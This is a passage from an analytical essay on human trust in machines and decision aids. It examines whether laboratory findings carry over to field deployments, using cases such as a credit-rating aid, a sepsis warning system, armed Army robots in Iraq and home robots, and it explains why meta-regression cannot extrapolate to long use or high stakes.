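The main conclusion, that people rely less on more complex aids, is weaker. Williams scored the complexity of each statistical model inside the aid by counting its variables, factors and connections. In the main analysis, ten more of these components reduced the odds of acceptance by about 30%. In a later check, ten more roughly doubled the odds, although the software failed to reach a stable solution. The two effects are in opposite directions, though Williams describes the check as consistent with the main result.

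A third version, in the appendix, found almost no relationship (p = 0.71). This version is probably the most appropriate, because it treats the statistical models as shared between users, while the main analysis treats each user's work with a model as a separate case. Only 27 models were in use, so there were at most 27 different values of complexity, however many decisions the employees made.

The 10.4% override rate also makes employees look more reliant on the aid than they were. Employees were allowed to bypass the statistical models and rate a customer on their own judgment, and they did so in 10,904 of 30,090 ratings. Williams excluded these ratings because no model's complexity applied to them. If the override rate was similar in all the remaining ratings, employees did without the aid's recommendation in about 43% of cases.

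Overriding the system required an extra procedure, so the firm's rules may have influenced this choice as much as employees' trust did. Laboratory participants can rarely avoid the system in this way, because the experimenter presents the advice on every trial and records whether they follow it.

The records could have shown how reliance changed with use, but Williams's measures were not suited to this. Williams measured familiarity as a user's total number of interactions in the dataset, which distinguishes heavy users from light ones but does not show whether a decision came early or late in a user's interactions. Familiarity had no significant effect. Another measure, supposedly the number of days a user had worked with the same model, reaches 165, although the study period was 86 days.

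Familiarity looks more beneficial in hospital records. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) examines two years' use of a sepsis warning system at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to another. Experience may have built their trust, but the same pattern would appear if some clinicians liked the system from the start and so responded more often throughout.

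### Armed robots behind sandbags

Hancock and colleagues took their story of soldiers refusing to use the armed robot SWORD (also written SWORDS) from a 2010 conference paper. But according to a report from the time, whether to use the robot was not the soldiers' decision.

In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson quotes an executive of the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, who said senior Army leaders were uncomfortable sending the three robots on combat missions. The Army instead kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Kevin Fahey, who oversaw the Army's ground combat systems, said the turret had moved without a command, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it."

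According to Gizmodo's *Combat robots not being withdrawn from Iraq, says company*, the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, counted only three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. Foster-Miller had an interest in making the problem sound small, but no account mentions a large number of failures.

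This case supports the view that reliability matters and suggests that a few alarming failures can outweigh a long record of normal operation. But the average soldier's trust would not have reliably predicted whether the Army used the robot. Fahey feared that one serious accident could prevent the Army from fielding armed robots for 10 to 20 years. A commander considering that risk may reasonably keep a robot still even if the soldier beside it would let it move.

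Distrust also limited the experience with the robots that might have corrected it. The executive called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the Army couldn't work out tactics without enough robots to train with. Hancock and colleagues know of other military robots that soldiers never took "out of the box," often because the robots had a bad reputation or looked complicated. People who never try a machine can't learn that its reputation is wrong, whereas participants in an experiment have to use it.

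### People who walk past or give up

In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) remotely controlled a delivery robot at three public sites over nine days and staged situations in which it got stuck. When it needed help, two lenses opened, and anyone who bent down to look could read what the problem was. Most people walked past without paying it much attention. The team added a waving flagpole and, when that didn't increase engagement much, a beep.

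An experimenter who recruits people to help a robot can't find out how many would ignore it on the street. The bystanders who were interviewed are probably more interested in robots than those who kept walking, since they stopped for the robot and then agreed to talk about it.

People can also stop using a robot at home after the novelty wears off. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) put 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused to use them or stopped. They conclude that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, but useful to keep them using it. A one-hour experiment could easily overestimate the value of a robot that is enjoyable but not very useful.

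Dropout can make trust appear to grow when it is falling. Suppose 60 households rate their robot 5.5 out of 7 in the first week and 40 households rate it 3.0, for an average of 4.5. By the sixth month, the 40 households have stopped using the robot and no longer answer the questionnaire. The other 60 now rate it 5.3. The average has risen from 4.5 to 5.3, although trust fell in every household that still answers. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each household's ratings with its own first rating, and by continuing to question households that have stopped using the robot.

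### Where field and laboratory results agree

The field evidence matches the meta-analyses most clearly on performance. Test pilots cared about unnecessary activations, and the Army lost confidence in a robot that moved by itself. Neither case gives an effect size, so they support the direction of the pooled effect but not its size.

The evidence is more mixed on whether one bad machine harms trust in others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which fighter pilots worked through realistic scenarios with several drones. An unreliable drone did not reduce their trust in similar ones. The earlier drone experiment found the same for students who got feedback, but not for those who got no information. Lyons, one of the researchers, says the result needs replication. The study tested real operators, but not on real missions.

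Other field results have no laboratory counterpart, because experiments rarely let participants bypass the machine or put it away, and rarely include a commander who can forbid its use. The table shows why these kinds of evidence are hard to pool.

| Evidence | What researchers or reporters recorded | Obstacle to pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Interviews with F-16 pilots | Interviews don't by themselves give a standard effect size |
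| Trial of Pilot Assist | Distraction and hands off the wheel | Behavior, not rated trust |
| Williams | Accepting or overriding a rating | Reliance, with no experimental comparison |
| Yu and colleagues | Bystanders' reactions and interviews | Few people engaged, and they chose to do so |
| Magnuson | A decision by Army leaders | A news report about three robots |

### Why a regression can't fill the gap

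Meta-analysts often use regression to ask whether effects differ with the characteristics of studies. For the effect Y of reliability on trust in study i, the model might be

Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × Dᵢ + β₂ × Sᵢ + ζᵢ + εᵢ

where D is how long people use the machine and S is how much they can lose. The slopes β₁ and β₂ are what a hospital or army would want to know, and ζ and ε are the differences between settings and the chance error.

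Suppose every study lasts the same short time d₀ and has the same low stakes s₀. The expected effect in a deployment with duration d and stakes s is then

(β₀ + β₁ × d₀ + β₂ × s₀) + β₁ × (d − d₀) + β₂ × (s − s₀)

The pooled average estimates the part in the first brackets. The data contain no information about the other two terms, because neither D nor S varies. More studies of the same kind would make the estimate of the first part more precise but would not help estimate the other two terms.

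For instance, an effect of 0.70 might halve with every ten hours of use. It would fall only to 0.65 in the first hour, a change that a typical experiment could not detect, but to 0.04 after 40 hours, about one working week. One-hour experiments could hardly distinguish it from an effect that stayed at 0.70 for years.

A little variation in duration doesn't help much. Imagine 20 studies, half lasting 30 minutes and half lasting an hour, and suppose that each doubling of duration changes the effect by the same amount. The squared standard error of the predicted average effect at duration x is

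s² × [1/k + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where k is the number of studies, x counts doublings, x̄ is the average duration on that scale, and s is how widely the effects scatter around the line. If s is 0.4, the 95% interval for the average effect after 100 hours extends about 2.7 standard deviations in each direction. Such a prediction is useless, and even this interval assumes that the pattern seen between 30 minutes and an hour continues for 100 hours.

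Adding field studies can also make it hard to separate the effects of long use and high stakes, if every field study has both. Suppose short, low-stakes experiments average 0.7 and long, high-stakes field studies average 0.4. Long use may have reduced the effect by 0.3 while stakes made no difference, or long use may have reduced it by 0.5 while higher stakes raised it by 0.2. For a hospital introducing a high-stakes system that its staff have not yet used, the expected effect would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

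Separating the effects of long use from those of real danger requires studies that have one without the other. People can use a robot at home for a long time with little at stake, while a first ride in a driverless taxi involves real danger.

### Do laboratory effects usually hold in the field?

Extrapolating without data is sometimes reasonable if similar extrapolations have worked before. Psychologists have checked how well laboratory results match field results by pairing the two on the same topic. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared average effects for 38 topics and found a correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field effects. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended the comparison to 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.64.

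The results varied a lot by subfield. If field effects have a standard deviation of 1 across topics, knowing the laboratory effect reduces that standard deviation to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between laboratory and field effects.

| Pairs compared | Correlation | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, all topics | 0.73 | 68% |
| Mitchell, all topics | 0.64 | 77% |
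| Mitchell, industrial and organizational psychology | 0.89 | 46% |
| Mitchell, social psychology | 0.53 | 85% |

These comparisons are the best general defense of the trust experiments, because they show that a laboratory setting alone is not a good reason to dismiss an effect. Mitchell also found that large laboratory effects carried over to the field more reliably than small and medium ones, which gives some reason to expect that the effect of a machine's performance on trust will carry over too.

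Research on trust in machines partly resembles each of these subfields. Studies of how operators respond to a faulty alarm are like industrial psychology, while studies of how people react to a robot's face or politeness are like social psychology, where about a quarter of the effects changed sign in the field. So the results on a machine's performance are probably safer to apply than those on its appearance and manner. This is an argument by analogy, since neither compilation was about trust in machines.

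Laboratory and field effects can also be highly correlated but differ in size. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would be 1. A designer who relied on the laboratory results would then rank the factors correctly but expect twice the benefit that each gives in the field. A field study can be short, such as a ten-minute experiment in a shopping center, so the correlations provide little evidence about the second month of a deployment.

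### What one employer can tell another

Field data can measure an effect precisely at one firm and still be a poor guide to the effect at another. Suppose the true effect of a factor is normally distributed across firms with a standard deviation of 0.35, the same as in the invented robot experiments. Even if one firm's records measured its own effect perfectly, the 95% range for the effect at another firm would extend 0.97 above and below it (1.96 × √2 × 0.35).

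Employers could make field studies much more informative by introducing a system in stages. If a firm with 20 branches chose at random which ten got a decision aid first, researchers could compare branches with and without it in the same month. They could measure reliance and trust every month, keep surveying employees who had stopped using the aid, and record who was free to refuse it. Changing the aid's reliability on purpose would often be unethical, but the firm could randomize the training or the explanations.

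Such a study requires an employer's cooperation, which few researchers can get. Williams had access to thousands of real decisions, but only under the firm's oversight and without much of the information needed to explain them. Military researchers also face security restrictions. A company whose employees distrust its new system has little reason to invite researchers in, so published field studies may come disproportionately from deployments that went well.
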